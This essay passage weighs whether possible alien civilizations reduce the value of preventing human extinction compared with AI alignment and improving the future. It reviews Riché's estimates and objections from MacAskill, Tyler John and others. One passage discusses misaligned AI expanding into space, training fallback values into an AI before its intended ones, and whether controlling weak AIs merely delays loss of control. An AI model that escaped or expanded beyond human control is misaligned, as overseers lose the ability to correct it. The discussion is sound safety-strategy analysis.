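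The change could affect how donors spend money. Riché estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this area, gave 4% of its 2024 grants to work on pandemics and biosecurity and 18.4% to work on the risks of advanced AI. If his argument is right, a donor who cared only about the far future should move some of the pandemic money to AI. In practice, the same work often makes extinction less likely and also makes the future better if we survive. Handling the arrival of superintelligence more carefully does both. A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online written debate, found it surprisingly hard to name work whose priority would change much.

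Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding is the least familiar kind of work. Riché suggests developers could first train a system towards the values they would want it to have if alignment failed, such as no interest in settling space. If the system accepted correction, they could then give it the values they really wanted.

By the same reasoning, methods that control only weak AIs could make the far future worse if they merely delayed the loss of control, because a weak misaligned AI is more likely than a strong one to destroy humanity without being able to expand. Riché thinks the existence of aliens is unlikely to make such work harmful overall. His calculations also leave out everyone alive today, for whom extinction would be just as bad regardless of how many aliens there were.

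All of these calculations treat value as proportional to resources. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill questions this with the example of a large, free and peaceful society that never leaves the solar system and ends when the Sun does. A civilization that used every star we could affect might be 10²² times as large, but he finds it hard to believe that the solar-system society has less than 1/10²² of the value. If each civilization's value levels off as it grows, aliens who added our galaxies to their own would hardly make up for the loss of humanity, so preventing human extinction would keep most of its worth.

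### Whether 90% is a fair estimate

Riché uses 90% for similarity to be cautious, but he guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value as ours per unit of resources. He gives only a 50% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.90 and 1.05, and an 80% chance that it lies between 0.25 and 2. He bases his guess largely on the mediocrity principle, treating our civilization as typical because we know so little about how ancestry affects the distant future.

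The worth of alignment also depends on what aliens are 90% as good as. Riché compares them with an average civilization from Earth, which might be misaligned, while the first example in this section compared them with an aligned one. In his more optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and half of misaligned AIs expand. Two-thirds of the civilizations that spread from Earth are then aligned, so their average value is 0.67. If aliens are 90% as good as that average, A is 0.6 and alignment is worth 0.75, not 0.62.

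Mixing up the two comparisons would imply that preventing extinction does harm. A civilization from Earth would be worth 0.67 on average, while aliens would produce 0.84 × 0.9, or 0.76, with the same resources. The aliens would come out ahead only because the calculation allowed for our failures and not for theirs.

In Riché's pessimistic scenario, humanity has only a 1% chance of success. If aliens are much like us, they nearly always fail too, and A is about 0.02. Alignment is then worth 0.99, almost as much as if there were no aliens. To expect that humanity will probably fail but aliens will make up for it, one must also believe, as Soares does, that most aliens are better at alignment than we are.

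The worth of alignment varies greatly across the wide range that Riché gives for similarity. In his optimistic scenario, alignment would be worth 0.93 at a ratio of 0.25 and 0.44 at a ratio of 2.

The estimate also depends on the standard for judging futures. Riché judges them impartially. On this view, anyone who values something just because humans value it should also value what aliens value just because their species does, so humans and aliens start out roughly symmetrical. That symmetry disappears if we judge futures by what humans would want on reflection, and Soares expects alien futures to be far worse than ours. By that standard, an A of 0.1 seems at least as reasonable as 0.9, and it would make alignment worth 0.96.

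### We can steer our own future

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied differently in the same symposium. He found it implausible that human and alien civilizations would be similar in value, because he has some control over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do. He also thinks the best possible futures are vastly better than ordinary ones. Riché answered that the claim of similarity was about the average value of the two futures, not who can control them. John said he had understood this, but meant that the human future could go in many directions and people could push it towards better ones.

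MacAskill turned this into an objection to the mediocrity principle. Suppose Earth's future has a value of V, and everyone working together could raise it to V+. It seems arbitrary to assume that aliens will produce V rather than V+. He thinks we should instead compare our prospects with those of a civilization picked at random, and that we might reasonably conclude ours are quite a bit better or worse.

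Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if the possible values differ by less than 1%. He accepted that the difference could be larger for people who chose the values of the first superintelligence. A difference of less than 1% may describe what one ordinary person can change, but it does not fit his model, in which an aligned civilization is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. If humanity raised the share of aligned outcomes from one-half to two-thirds, the average value would rise by a third.

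John's objection counts against the 90% figure, but it supports Riché's order of priorities. If people can make a surviving civilization much better, improving it may be worth more than making sure it survives. John thinks a civilization from Earth would by default achieve only about 0.0001% of the value it could. He calculates that a 1% greater chance of making the best use of 1% of the universe would be worth 100 times as much as avoiding extinction. Those numbers are guesses and depend on his view that almost everyone else would use the stars badly.

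The effects of steering also have to last. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while changes to a society's values may fade over the centuries unless value lock-in preserves them. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, whereas Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

Decision theory affects this reply too. John's claim that we have no control over aliens is true if control means causing what they do. But r may be so low under causal decision theory that aliens hardly matter. Evidential decision theory makes r high, but it also treats our choices as evidence about what similar civilizations choose. If we take alignment seriously, civilizations that reason as we do probably do too, which would make their futures better.

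Even a high r leaves a lot of value in preventing extinction. MacAskill suggested that aliens could reduce that value by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed, unless aliens turn out to be much more common than current estimates imply. Differences in cost can matter more than a reduction of that size. If a million dollars reduced the risk of extinction from pandemics ten times as much as it reduced the risk from misaligned AI, preventing pandemics could still be the better use of the money even if aliens reduced its worth by 75%.
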